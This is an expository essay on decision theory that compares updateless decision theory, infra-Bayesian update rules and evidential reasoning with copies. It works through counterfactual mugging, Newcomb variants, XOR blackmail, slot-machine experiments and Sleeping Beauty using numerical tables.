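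An updateless agent can learn from experience when its prior allows for it, as the urn example shows. The objection is that it keeps judging its policy by the prior even after it has come to see the prior as foolish. This is more likely with an earlier prior, because the agent knew less then.

The agent could use a prior from a later time, when it already knew the basic facts about its world. But then it could simply have committed itself at that time, unless it had too many possible commitments to think through at once. Alternatively, an EDT agent could choose policies using everything it knows now and bind itself to follow them in the future. Such an agent still refuses to pay in Nesov's version, where it first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails. It also needs some protection against committing too early, because if it can bind itself from the moment it exists, it may make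 its most lasting commitments when it knows least.

### Changing the prior without conditioning

Open-minded updatelessness lets the agent revise its prior in two cases: when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never thought of, and when it changes its mind about what makes a prior reasonable after reflection. It then evaluates policies from the revised prior. Seeing tails is neither of these cases, so the agent still pays Omega.

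A design problem shows the appeal of letting an agent revise its prior. Suppose an engineer wants a machine to act on her own prior, but she can't state it exactly. She has narrowed it down to two candidates, and acting on the wrong one, or even on an equal mixture of the two, would be disastrous. She would want the machine to find out which is right and discard the other. People don't know their own priors exactly either, so they have a similar reason to keep revising them.

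A looser version lets the prior follow the evidence after a delay. It differs from standard UDT when Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Each payment is worth $4,950 under the prior, so a standard updateless agent pays every week. If the coin landed tails, it has paid $260,000 after 50 years. An agent with a delayed prior pays for a while and then stops. Supporters of standard UDT can reply that the weekly payments are one large mugging in instalments, and that an agent who accepts the odds once should accept them at any size it can afford.

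Bargaining theory also provides a way to stop partway. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will ask five times about the same toss. If the agent pays k times, it ends with 500 − 100k dollars on tails and 500 + 10,000k on heads. The agent treats the two branches as parties to a bargain and chooses k to maximise the product of these amounts. The product is 6.15 million for k = 2 and 6.10 million for k = 3, so the agent pays twice. If it maximised expected money instead, it would pay all five times and end up with nothing on tails.

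All these compromises face a general difficulty. Information helps an agent choose well, but other agents may be able to exploit choices that depend on it. For any one piece of information, the agent can't both use it and avoid this risk. It could decide whether to be updateless about each piece of information separately, but if it uses the information to decide, it has already updated, and if it doesn't, it depends on its prior again. Omega could even reward agents that never revise their priors, so open-minded revision isn't always safe.

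Committing to a policy before learning anything can go badly in bargaining. Two agents can share $100 if their demands total no more than that. Each believes, under its prior, that the other will probably give way to a firm demand, so each commits to demanding $70 before learning anything about the other. Both get nothing, even though each followed the policy that was best under its prior. An agent that had waited to see the other's commitment could have taken $30, but a reputation for waiting would invite others to demand $70. No general rule seems to avoid this choice between committing early and waiting, though an agent may know enough about its surroundings to judge which facts it can safely learn.

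### Who gets the benefit?

Some uses of updatelessness depend less on the prior. Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes cases by who receives the gain.

In a variant of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. It runs the predictor's program, finds out whether the opaque box is full, and then takes both boxes. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can work out in general terms that such an agent will take both, so it leaves the opaque box empty. If the agent instead settles on taking only the opaque box without running the predictor's program, the predictor can foresee that too, and the agent gets the million.

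Demski calls this all-upside updatelessness, because the gain goes to the agent making the choice. He calls counterfactual mugging mixed-upside, because the gain goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes in, and the size of the gain depends on the prior. Lizards and youthful mistakes are mainly a problem for mixed-upside cases. Demski suggests that an agent might want two mechanisms, one with strong guarantees for all-upside cases and a more approximate one for mixed-upside cases.

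A reader objected that an agent able to rewrite itself would drop a partly updateless theory as soon as it foresaw a counterfactual mugging, so studying such a theory has little point. Demski replied that it may be impossible to combine full updatelessness with uncertainty about mathematics.

### Updatelessness about mathematics

Omega can replace the coin with a mathematical question, such as whether some very large number is prime. An agent that hasn't done the calculation may think both answers are equally likely. If it later learns the answer and still wants to treat the question like a coin, it must give weight to a world where the arithmetic gives the other answer.

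Demski wants the agent to be ignorant enough to pay but informed enough to understand the game. Many quick tests can make a number look more or less likely to be prime, and he sees no clear point at which the agent should stop applying them and fix its policy. Its policy may be terrible if it stops too early, but if it goes on too long, it learns the answer and refuses to pay.

Suppose Omega asks you for $1 and says it would have given you $100 if the second prime number were 4. A reader of Demski's post thought you probably shouldn't pay. Demski pointed out that this may depend on how Omega chose the statement. If its method was equally likely to produce true and false statements, paying could be part of a policy that does well on average, even when the particular statement is absurd.

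Another reader modelled the agent as a program that searches for short proofs, in a game where only a long proof can settle the mathematical question. The agent does pay, but partly because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. To work that out, it would have to know that the question has no easy answer, and an agent too weak to find the answer is also too weak to prove that the answer is hard to find. Demski replied that the agent could still make a good guess from experience. Using logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before proving them, it might soon become confident that the question is hard. It could then think for a short, fixed time and choose a policy, although its early guesses might be poor.

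A simpler proposal is to update on computations but not on observations. This agent pays when the coin lands tails, because it only observed the result and doesn't update on observations. It refuses to pay once it has calculated the answer to Omega's mathematical question. It never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it won't rush into commitments before working out their consequences. Its supporters accept that it will lose out on some mathematical bets that would have looked good in advance. They expect such bets to be rare, and the agent could commit to paying beforehand if it saw one coming.

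Critics doubt that the line between computing and observing is sharp. Someone who looks up a digit of π in a printed table has made an observation, but has learned something they could have calculated. Supporters can reply that only calculations the agent performs internally count as computations. That makes the rule clear enough to follow, but other agents may not follow it. An agent that is updateless about mathematics might commit to demanding terms before doing the calculations, and so gain an advantage over one that always calculates before committing.

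### Planning for everything in advance

UDT 1.1 also requires an enormous amount of computation. Suppose the umbrella walker plans for ten days, hears "rain" or "dry" each morning, and lets her choice depend on every forecast so far. There are 2 possible histories on the first day, 4 on the second and 1,024 on the tenth, which makes 2,046 across all ten days. With two acts for each history, she has 2^2,046 policies, a number with 616 digits. Dai described his algorithm as a brute-force search only for simplicity, and expected a practical agent to do something cleverer.

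The walker can avoid all this work because her sum splits into a separate part for each forecast, so she only has to condition on each forecast as it comes. She couldn't do this if the branches were linked. In the worst case, the world might reward only an agent that follows one particular policy in every possible history, and the agent could find that policy only by checking the policies. Its prior would also have to describe how the world responds to each policy.

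No method can handle every world of that kind, so a practical version of UDT has to assume that the links between branches are limited. In counterfactual mugging, only the entry for "tails" affects the payoff in another branch, so the agent can use its prior to compare the two options for that entry and make its ordinary decisions by conditioning.

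## Can an update rule carry what choice needs from the branches ruled out?

UDT gets an agent to pay Omega by leaving the posterior out of the decision. Another approach lets the agent update on tails and act on the result, but changes what the update keeps. When an updateful agent conditions on tails, it discards the $5,000 that a policy of paying earns on heads. If the agent recorded that number before discarding the heads branch, it could add the $5,000 back to the value of paying when comparing its options.

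Infra-Bayesianism is the most developed theory of this kind. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, under the names Vanessa and Diffractor. Filan (2021) interviewed Kosoy, then a research associate at MIRI, about the theory. Kosoy and Appel now call their 2020 notation obsolete and recommend that newcomers start with Brittany Gelb's five-part course, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

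### Choosing by the worst case

Kosoy and Appel built the theory for a different problem. The usual guarantees for a Bayesian agent assume that one of its hypotheses describes its surroundings correctly. But the world contains the agent and other agents at least as complicated, so the agent can't hold a complete description of it. The agent may still know something useful, for example that every second digit of a sequence is 0, and know nothing about the other digits.

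An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore a set of probability distributions. For the digits, the set contains all distributions under which every second digit is certain to be 0. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. It values each policy by its expected utility under the distribution least favourable to that policy, and picks the policy with the highest value.

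In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent of this type and tested it on two slot machines. The first machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process picks new probabilities before every pull. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent always pulls the second machine. It does this even if the first machine pays more often for a while, because the process might lower that machine's probability once the agent switches.

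The agent can still hold ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them, including probabilities over several hypotheses. It takes the worst case only within a set, and over expected utilities rather than single outcomes, so an agent that knows a coin is fair doesn't assume it will land badly.

### A game in which updating spoils the plan

Kosoy and Appel use a small game to show why a set of distributions is hard to update. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". One of two sets of payoffs applies, and the agent has no probability for either.

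- COPY: the agent earns 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 if it doesn't.
- REVERSE HEADS: if the coin landed heads, "tails" earns 1 and "heads" earns 0. If it landed tails, both answers earn 0.5.

An agent that always says "tails" earns an average of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS.

| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
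| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best policy is to say "tails" whatever the coin shows. If the coin lands heads and the agent conditions each distribution separately, "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers then have a worst case of 0, so the agent has lost its reason to say "tails".

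A reader of the post proposed a small change to REVERSE HEADS that turns this tie into a reversal, in which "heads" after heads earns 0.1 instead of 0. Always saying "tails" is still the best policy, with a worst case of 0.5 compared with 0.3 for matching the coin. But once the coin has landed heads, the worst case is 0.1 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", so the agent abandons its plan. This happens without a predictor or any change in the agent's utilities.

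Conditioning on heads causes trouble because it discards the tails branch's contribution to the agent's expected utility. If the agent would say "tails" in that branch, the branch adds 0.5 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. REVERSE HEADS is therefore the greater risk, and saying "tails" after heads protects the agent against it. Without those contributions, the two sets of payoffs look equally risky.

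### Keeping a measure and a number

The repair follows from splitting the sum again. Let h be a complete history of what the agent sees and does, m(h) its probability under one member of the set, and U(h) its utility. When the agent observes E, the expected utility under that member divides into two parts:

Σ_{h in E} m(h) × U(h) + Σ_{h not in E} m(h) × U(h).

The agent's remaining choices affect only the sum on the left. The sum on the right depends on what the agent's policy prescribes in branches that E rules out, so for a given policy and member it is a fixed number, the off-branch value. The agent can record this number and forget the histories used to compute it.

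An infra-Bayesian agent therefore replaces each distribution with a pair (m, b), which Kosoy and Appel call an affine measure. Here m holds the original probabilities of the histories that are still possible, and b holds the off-branch value. For an ordinary distribution, b starts at 0. The value of an option under a pair is Σ m(h) × U(h) + b, and its value under the whole set is the lowest of these. After observing E, the agent changes each pair to

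(m restricted to E, b + Σ_{h not in E} m(h) × U(h)).

Suppose the agent in the coin game would say "tails" after tails. When the coin lands heads, the COPY and REVERSE HEADS pairs each have 0.5 of probability left on heads, but b is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS.

| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
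| "Tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails". The numbers for its options are the same as those it had before the toss for two policies, matching the coin and always saying "tails", because the update only regrouped the terms. So if the agent keeps to its plan in the other branches, it ranks its options after the observation the same way it ranked the corresponding policies before.

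Kosoy and Appel consider only policies that don't randomise. An agent that could randomise would do better still by saying "tails" three-quarters of the time after heads, which guarantees 0.625. The pairs lead to the same answer after the toss, whereas an agent that had conditioned separately would randomise evenly and guarantee only 0.5.

The probabilities in m are deliberately left adding up to less than 1. If one member gave E a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, scaling both back up to 1 would discard the fact that E was 50 times likelier under the first. Without b, however, the second member could contribute at most 0.01 when utilities lie between 0 and 1, so it would nearly always be the worst case. The agent would then focus on the member that its evidence counts against. Adding b corrects this by including the policy's expected utility from the histories where E doesn't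 happen, which make up the other 99% of that member's probability.

After an update, the agent can rescale the whole set of pairs so that a constant utility of 0 has value 0 and a constant utility of 1 has value 1. It shifts and stretches every pair by the same amounts, so its ranking of the options doesn't change. In the coin game, it subtracts 0.25 and doubles the result, so the worst cases become 0 and 0.5.

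If the set has only one member, b is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and rescaling m gives the ordinary posterior. Aryal and colleagues tested this by giving a Bayesian agent and an infra-Bayesian agent the same single prior over a pair of slot machines. The two agents' results were identical in all four versions of the game.

### Giving unlimited reward for a wrong prediction

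To represent Omega, the theory must also let payoffs depend on what the agent *would* do. Kosoy and Appel build a set with one member for each policy that a predictor might expect, and fix the prediction within each member. This creates impossible combinations, in which a perfect predictor expects one thing and the agent does another. They therefore give the agent an unlimited reward, called Nirvana, whenever its act contradicts the prediction. Since the agent judges each policy only by its worst case, it never counts on this reward, and the impossible combinations don't affect its choice.

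In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the set has two members. If the predictor expects one box, taking one box earns $1,000,000 and taking both leads to Nirvana. If it expects both boxes, taking both earns $1,000 and taking one leads to Nirvana. The worst case is $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one.

Kosoy and Appel first thought of the imaginary paradise as a trick, but newer versions get the same effect from the definitions. In *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, the fifth part of the course, Gelb allows the probabilities in a distribution to add up to less than 1. She calls the result a "contribution" and interprets the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction. When an act contradicts the prediction, the history ends and its probability goes missing.

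Gelb measures losses from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), so her agent minimises its highest expected loss. Missing probability adds no loss, so a contradiction is as good as the best possible outcome. Her hypotheses use supracontributions, which are closed, convex sets of contributions. Each set includes the contribution that is zero everywhere and every contribution that is nowhere larger than some member of the set.

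### The mugging after tails

In counterfactual mugging, the set again has two members, one for each prediction Omega might have made. The agent gives them no probabilities. Before the toss, paying is worth $4,950 if Omega predicted payment, and refusing is worth $0 if Omega predicted refusal. Either policy has unlimited value if Omega predicted the other, because the agent then contradicts Omega whenever the coin lands tails. The worst case is $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the best policy is to pay.

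Gelb gets the same result with heads and tails swapped. Her scale counts winning $10,000 as a loss of 0 and paying $100 as a loss of 1. The worst-case loss is 0.5 for a policy of paying and about 0.99 for a policy of refusing, equivalent to $4,950 and $0.

Her calculation compares policies before the toss. Applying Kosoy and Appel's update rule to the same two members shows what the agent does after tails. Each member has 0.5 of probability left on tails. If Omega predicted payment, the heads branch was worth 0.5 × $10,000, so b = $5,000. If Omega predicted refusal, the heads branch was worth nothing, so b = $0.

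| Act after tails | Omega predicted payment | Omega predicted refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950 | Unlimited | $4,950 |
| Refuse | Unlimited | 0.5 × $0 + $0 = $0 | $0 |

The agent has updated on tails, and it pays.

The agent needs both b and Nirvana to pay. The b term keeps the heads branch in the calculation, and Nirvana, the reward for contradicting Omega's prediction, links the agent's act to that prediction. Without b, paying has a worst case of −$50 and refusing has a worst case of $0, so the agent refuses. With b but without Nirvana, paying is worth $4,950 or −$50, depending on the prediction, and refusing is worth $5,000 or $0. Refusing is then better by $50 whatever Omega predicted, so the agent still refuses.

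The pair also lets the agent turn down the bookmaker's bet on heads and still pay Omega, and no single probability for heads could produce both choices. The agent turns down the bet because m has no probability left on heads, which makes the bet a sure loss. It pays Omega because b still includes the $5,000 that depends on Omega's prediction.

This doesn't mean that an infra-Bayesian agent always hands over money when a predictor asks. In XOR blackmail, another of Gelb's examples, an agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict whether the agent will pay, sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent won't. An EDT agent pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites.

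The same derivation works here. If the blackmailer predicted payment, the letter arrives in the 99% of cases without termites, and b is −$10,000 for the other 1%. Paying is then worth 0.99 × (−$1,000) − $10,000 = −$10,990. If the blackmailer predicted refusal, the letter arrives only with termites, b is $0, and refusing is worth 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,000. The other two combinations are contradictions. So the agent refuses, as Gelb also finds by comparing policies in advance. Paying wouldn't have changed the chance of termites, but the agent would have received letters more often.

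### What goes into b

The infra-Bayesian agent needs no separate instruction to ignore that the coin landed tails. But it gets its $5,000 by multiplying the prior probability of heads by the payout on heads, as an updateless agent does. UDT keeps the whole prior, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent keeps the part that is still possible and one number for each member of its set. This saves memory, but it doesn't give an agent that refuses to pay after seeing tails a new reason to care about heads.

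In Aryal and colleagues' general form of the update rule, a function g assigns a value to the histories outside E. They set g equal to the agent's own utility function, which gives b = $5,000 when Omega predicted payment. If g were zero everywhere, b would be $0 under both predictions and the agent would refuse. The arithmetic of updating works with either g. They use the agent's own utilities to make its later choices agree with its earlier ranking of policies, so a refuser can question g just as they questioned the prior.

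Because b is an amount of utility, it also mixes beliefs with goals. Two people with the same prior who see the same dark clouds should assign the same probability to rain, even if one is a farmer hoping for it, but their values of b would generally differ. If an agent's goals change after an update, b still reflects what the lost branches were worth under the old goals, and the agent may no longer have the information to recalculate it.

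In the coin game, b also depends on the agent's plan. Suppose the agent would mistakenly say "heads" after tails. The tails branch then adds nothing in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Including that contribution, saying "heads" after the coin lands heads is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0 and 0.75. The worst cases are 0.25 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", so this agent should say "heads". An agent that would have said "tails" after tails should say "tails". The two agents have the same evidence, hypotheses and goals, and differ only in what they would have done in a branch that didn't happen.

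So the agent has to know its plan for the other branches before it can update. It could find the best policy in advance, as UDT 1.1 does, and calculate b from that policy. The update would then lead the agent to carry out the policy it had already found. Counterfactual mugging is simpler because the agent has nothing to decide if the coin lands heads, and b depends only on Omega's prediction.

Economists have found that updating depends on plans in a similar way. Hanany and Klibanoff devised update rules for agents that choose by the worst case over a set of probability distributions. Such an agent first finds its best plan. When news arrives, it applies Bayes' rule to only some of its distributions, selected so that the plan is still best. The selection depends on the news, the options the agent had and the plan it chose.

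Galanis's urn has 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow. Suppose an agent can bet on "black" or "red", plans to bet on "black", and then learns that the ball drawn isn't yellow. It can preserve its plan by keeping only the distributions with at most 40 red balls. Now suppose the options are "black or yellow" and "red or yellow", and the agent plans to bet on "red or yellow". After the same news, it can preserve this plan by keeping only the distributions with at least 40 red balls. The urn, the news and the remaining choice between black and red are the same in both cases, but the agent ends up with nearly opposite beliefs about the number of red balls.

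An infra-Bayesian agent can keep every distribution in both choices, because b accounts for what the bets pay on yellow. In the choice between "black" and "red", yellow pays nothing, so b is 0. Black has a worst case of 40/120 and red has a worst case of 0, so the agent bets on black. In the other choice, both bets win on yellow, so b is (80 − r)/120 if there are r red balls. The bet on "red or yellow" is then worth r/120 + (80 − r)/120 = 80/120 for every r, whereas "black or yellow" is worth only 40/120 if all 80 balls are red, so the agent keeps its bet on "red or yellow". Only b depends on the bets, and m is the same in both choices.

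*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) defends agents that give up their plans. In its model, the agent uses the news to judge its distributions and applies Bayes' rule only to those it still finds plausible enough. The announcement "not yellow" is most likely if the urn contains no yellow balls, so under the strictest version of the rule, the agent keeps only the distribution with 80 red balls and switches from black to red. The paper argues that a decision maker might find such a reversal defensible because it has learned something from the news about which distributions to trust. An infra-Bayesian agent also records how likely each distribution made the news, in the total size of m, but it doesn't let this overturn a plan that already accounted for every possible announcement.

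### Predictions that the agent can't expose

Infra-Bayesian theory distinguishes hypotheses by how payoffs may depend on the agent. Under a *causal* hypothesis, payoffs depend only on what the agent actually does, as in the umbrella example. Under an *acausal* hypothesis, they may depend in any way on its whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. Under a *pseudocausal* hypothesis, which lies between these, payoffs may depend on the policy, but if a predictor gets the policy wrong, there must be some chance that the agent's actions will reveal the error.

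Counterfactual mugging meets the pseudocausal condition because the coin lands tails half the time, and the agent's answer then shows whether Omega predicted correctly. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the million is there only if the predictor expects the agent to leave the $1,000 after seeing the million. This version doesn't meet the condition if the predictor is perfect.

Suppose an agent would leave the $1,000 if it saw the million, and would take both boxes if the second were empty. Its set includes a member where the predictor wrongly expects it to take both boxes even when the second is full, and so leaves the second empty. The agent then takes both and gets $1,000, which is its policy's worst case. It never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction. An agent that takes both boxes whatever it sees has the same worst case. The theory therefore treats the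 two policies as equally good, although against a real perfect predictor the first would earn $1,000,000 and the second $1,000.

The agent remains indifferent between the two acts even when it sees the million. Under the update rule, the member in which the box is empty has no probability left after the agent sees a full box, but it still has b = $1,000, which remains the worst case for both acts. In the mugging, b rightly keeps a ruled-out branch in the calculation, but here it lets a false prediction keep influencing the agent after its observation has refuted it.

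This can be fixed if the predictor sometimes errs. Suppose it fills the second box with probability ε even when it expects the agent to take both. An agent that would leave the $1,000 then has some chance of seeing a full box and proving the predictor wrong. If Nirvana is worth an unlimited amount, any positive ε removes the false prediction from consideration, and the agent leaves the $1,000. The predictor that MacDermott and colleagues describe, which errs 1% of the time, would cause no difficulty.

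Kosoy and Appel also describe a version in which Nirvana is worth only as much as the best ordinary outcome. This version is mathematically neater but handles fewer problems, because a small chance of a limited reward may not outweigh the harm of a false prediction. In Appel's example, the Egyptian god Anubis judges the dead by what they would do in some very unlikely situation in the afterlife. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, a wrong judgement lowers the agent's utility by 0.5, and the situation arises with probability 0.001. The chance to prove Anubis wrong adds at most 0.001 to expected utility, so the agent still has to worry about being misjudged.

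In Gelb's version, where a contradiction has the same limited value, a small ε helps only if the agent plays many times. In a single round of transparent Newcomb, leaving the $1,000 and taking it still have the same worst case. But if ε is 1% and the predictor is wrong about the agent in every round, the chance of avoiding a contradiction is only 37% over 100 rounds and less than 1% over 500. Leaving the $1,000 therefore becomes the better policy over enough rounds.

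Gelb calls a problem pseudocausal if it has a best policy that meets one condition. Any other policy must do equally well if it differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under that other policy. Transparent Newcomb does not meet this condition. Always taking both boxes differs from the best policy only in what it prescribes for a full box, which an agent that always takes both never sees, yet that agent earns far less. Gelb proves that if a pseudocausal problem is repeated and the agent cares enough about later rounds, the policies that are best by infra-Bayesian standards come arbitrarily close to the best possible result.

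She describes the theory as an approximation to FDT with the advantage of being precise enough to run as a program. FDT recommends the best policy even in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, but it requires an account of what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output. The agent in Gelb's models doesn't need such an account because the programmer lists the possible predictions and marks the contradictions. The programmer still has to know which parts of the world depend on the agent's policy before writing the model.

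Aryal and colleagues' agent is a program that plays Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque one. It takes one box if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, which is the best policy. But they give the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has nothing to learn from its observations. Their experiment shows that the agent can choose a good policy when payoffs depend on the policy, but it doesn't test whether an agent can update on tails and still pay.

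### Does the worst case deserve this role?

Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory for his *Alignment Newsletter*, saw nothing in the examples that required the agent to choose by the worst case. He suggested that an agent could judge each policy by its *best* case and behave the same way, as long as a wrong prediction brought an unlimited penalty. Kosoy agreed that this would work in Newcomb's problem.

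The best-case rule also works in the mugging. After tails, paying is worth $4,950 if Omega predicted payment and has an unlimited penalty if Omega predicted refusal, so its best case is $4,950. The best case for refusing is $0. The agent therefore pays, as it does under the worst-case rule. The agent only needs some way to discard the combinations in which Omega is wrong, so the mugging gives no reason to prefer pessimism to optimism.

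Kosoy defends pessimism with an argument about learning. Suppose that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, meaning that its set of distributions includes the real one, and that the agent's hypotheses are learnable. Over a long enough time, the agent will then earn at least what the true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case. An agent that judged policies by their best case would have no such guarantee, because it might choose a policy that does well only under a favourable distribution that isn't the real one. This is a good reason for an agent that acts many times to choose by the worst case, but a weaker one in Nesov's problem, where Omega appears only once.

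Shah also worried that pessimism could stop an agent from using what it knows. Suppose someone else chooses every second digit in a sequence, and the agent suspects that they favour 1 slightly. An ordinary agent would make a small bet on 1, but an agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about those digits would never bet on them. Appel replied that the agent should also have a more specific hypothesis in which the digits are partly predictable. It would then bet occasionally, and stop if it kept losing.

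Other readers asked whether the agent would spend its life preparing for disasters. One pointed out that, in the worst case, he might have a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy answered that an agent can learn a hypothesis that puts an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and plan accordingly. A hypothesis on which everything goes badly whatever the agent does would not affect its choice, because it lowers the value of every policy equally. The agent is pessimistic only about matters about which its hypotheses give it no information.

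The answer therefore depends on which hypotheses the agent has and how much weight it gives them, and getting these wrong can lead to large losses. Aryal and colleagues measured such losses with two slot machines, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also had some chance of taking away 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability to being in a risky world, and the infra-Bayesian agent didn't. The researchers scored each agent by its regret, which is how far it fell short of the best policy for someone who knew everything about the world.

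When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6. A Bayesian agent that started with the correct 99% prior did equally well when it always took the option that looked best, but one that started with a prior of 1% had a median regret of 609.6. When only 1% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that knew this had a median regret of 0.4, compared with 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. Choosing the worse machine in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret per pull on average, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing it 99 times to avoid a trap that usually wasn't there.

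## Can updating and evidential choice count the same evidence twice?

In counterfactual mugging, an updateful agent gives no weight to a branch that still matters to its choice. Updating can also lead an agent to give evidence too much weight. An EDT agent with many copies may count the same evidence twice, once when it forms its beliefs and again when it works out what its choice is worth.

### A hundred calculators

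Paul Christiano devised a case that shows this, and *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) discusses it. An agent can bet on a mathematical statement that it thinks is 50% likely to be true. It checks the statement on a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and the calculator displays "true". Christiano thinks the agent should clearly bet as if the probability were now 99%.

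Suppose the agent is one of 100 identical copies spread across a very large universe. Each has its own calculator, and exactly 99 of the calculators are right. If the statement is true, 99 copies see "true", and if it is false, only one does. Any copy that sees "true" may take a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $L if it is false. Each copy cares about the copies' total winnings.

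An agent that sees "true" and conditions on it has a posterior of 0.99. If it follows EDT, it also treats its own bet as evidence that every other copy that sees "true" will bet. Betting is then worth

0.99 × 99 − 0.01 × 1 × L

dollars, which is positive as long as L is below 9,801. The agent would risk $9,800 to win $1, on the strength of a calculator that is wrong one time in a hundred.

The agent could have used its prior instead, or counted only its own bet. The table gives the value of betting and the longest odds the agent would accept in each case.

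| Probability used | Counts only its own bet | Counts every copy that bets with it |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior (0.99) | 0.99 − 0.01L: 99 to 1 | 0.99 × 99 − 0.01L: 9,801 to 1 |
| Prior (0.5) | 0.5 − 0.5L: 1 to 1 | 0.5 × 99 − 0.5L: 99 to 1 |

When the calculator reads "true", the agent should multiply its odds by 99. It can do this either by conditioning on the reading or by weighing 99 winners against one loser. An agent that does neither ignores the reading, while one that does both counts it twice and multiplies its odds by 99 two times.

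If L is 1,000, the agent that does both expects the copies to gain $88.01. But before anyone looked at a calculator, the policy of betting on "true" had an expected value of 0.5 × 99 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −$450.50. Over 1,000 statements, half of them true, the copies would actually win $49,500 and lose $500,000. The agent therefore can't easily defend its bet by saying that it cares only about the actual world, as an agent that refuses to pay Omega on tails can.

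### Which assumptions matter

The evidence is counted twice only if the agent cares about the other copies' money. If it wants only its own winnings, it leaves their bets out of the sum, and the posterior gives the right odds of 99 to 1. A CDT agent also gets 99 to 1 by updating, however much it cares about the other copies' money, because its bet doesn't cause them to bet.

The double counting also requires the copies to have separate calculators. If all 100 looked at the same display, they would all see "true" whether it was right or wrong. Betting would be worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 × L, so the number of copies wouldn't affect whether to bet. The problem arises because the number of linked bets depends on whether the claim being bet on is true.

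Finally, the double counting occurs only if the agent leaves out the copies that see "false". Suppose those copies can make the mirror-image bet, and the agent takes its own choice as evidence about theirs too. If all the copies bet, 99 win $1 and one loses $L, whether the statement is true or false. The total is 99 − L dollars whatever probability the agent gives the statement, so updating doesn't distort its choice.

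### Beliefs about which observer one is

Philosophers usually discuss this kind of belief using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails. They erase her memory of each awakening, so she can't tell one from another. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

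Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an observer favours a world in proportion to how many observers in it have the same evidence. Beauty wakes twice with the same evidence if the coin lands tails and once if it lands heads, so her probability for heads is 1/3. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which Neal (2006) discusses in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, she reasons as if she were a random member of a group of observers called the reference class. A random awakening would fit her evidence whether the coin landed heads or tails, so her probability for heads stays at 1/2. People who give these answers are called thirders and halfers.

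For the copies with calculators, SSA's posterior depends on the reference class. If the class contains all 100 copies, a random member sees "true" 99% of the time if the statement is true and 1% of the time if it is false, so the posterior is 0.99. SIA gives the same answer. But if the class contains only observers with exactly the agent's evidence, the agent can rule out a world only if nobody in it sees what the agent sees. At least one copy sees "true" either way, so the agent's probability that the statement is true stays at 0.5. An EDT agent with this belief bets at the right odds, but it has to treat a reading from a very reliable calculator as no evidence about the statement.

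*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) gives a simple test of these rules. De se beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is. On each awakening, Beauty chooses between Left, which pays $3 if the coin landed heads, and Right, which pays $2 if it landed tails. In a variant, Left pays $5. The table shows what each kind of Beauty thinks her options are worth.

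| Rule | Left pays $3 | Left pays $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan on Sunday | Left $1.50, Right $2.00 | Left $2.50, Right $2.00 |
| CDT thirder | Left $1.00, Right $1.33 | Left $1.67, Right $1.33 |
| EDT halfer | Left $1.50, Right $2.00 | Left $2.50, Right $2.00 |
| CDT halfer | Left $1.50, Right $1.00 | Left $2.50, Right $1.00 |
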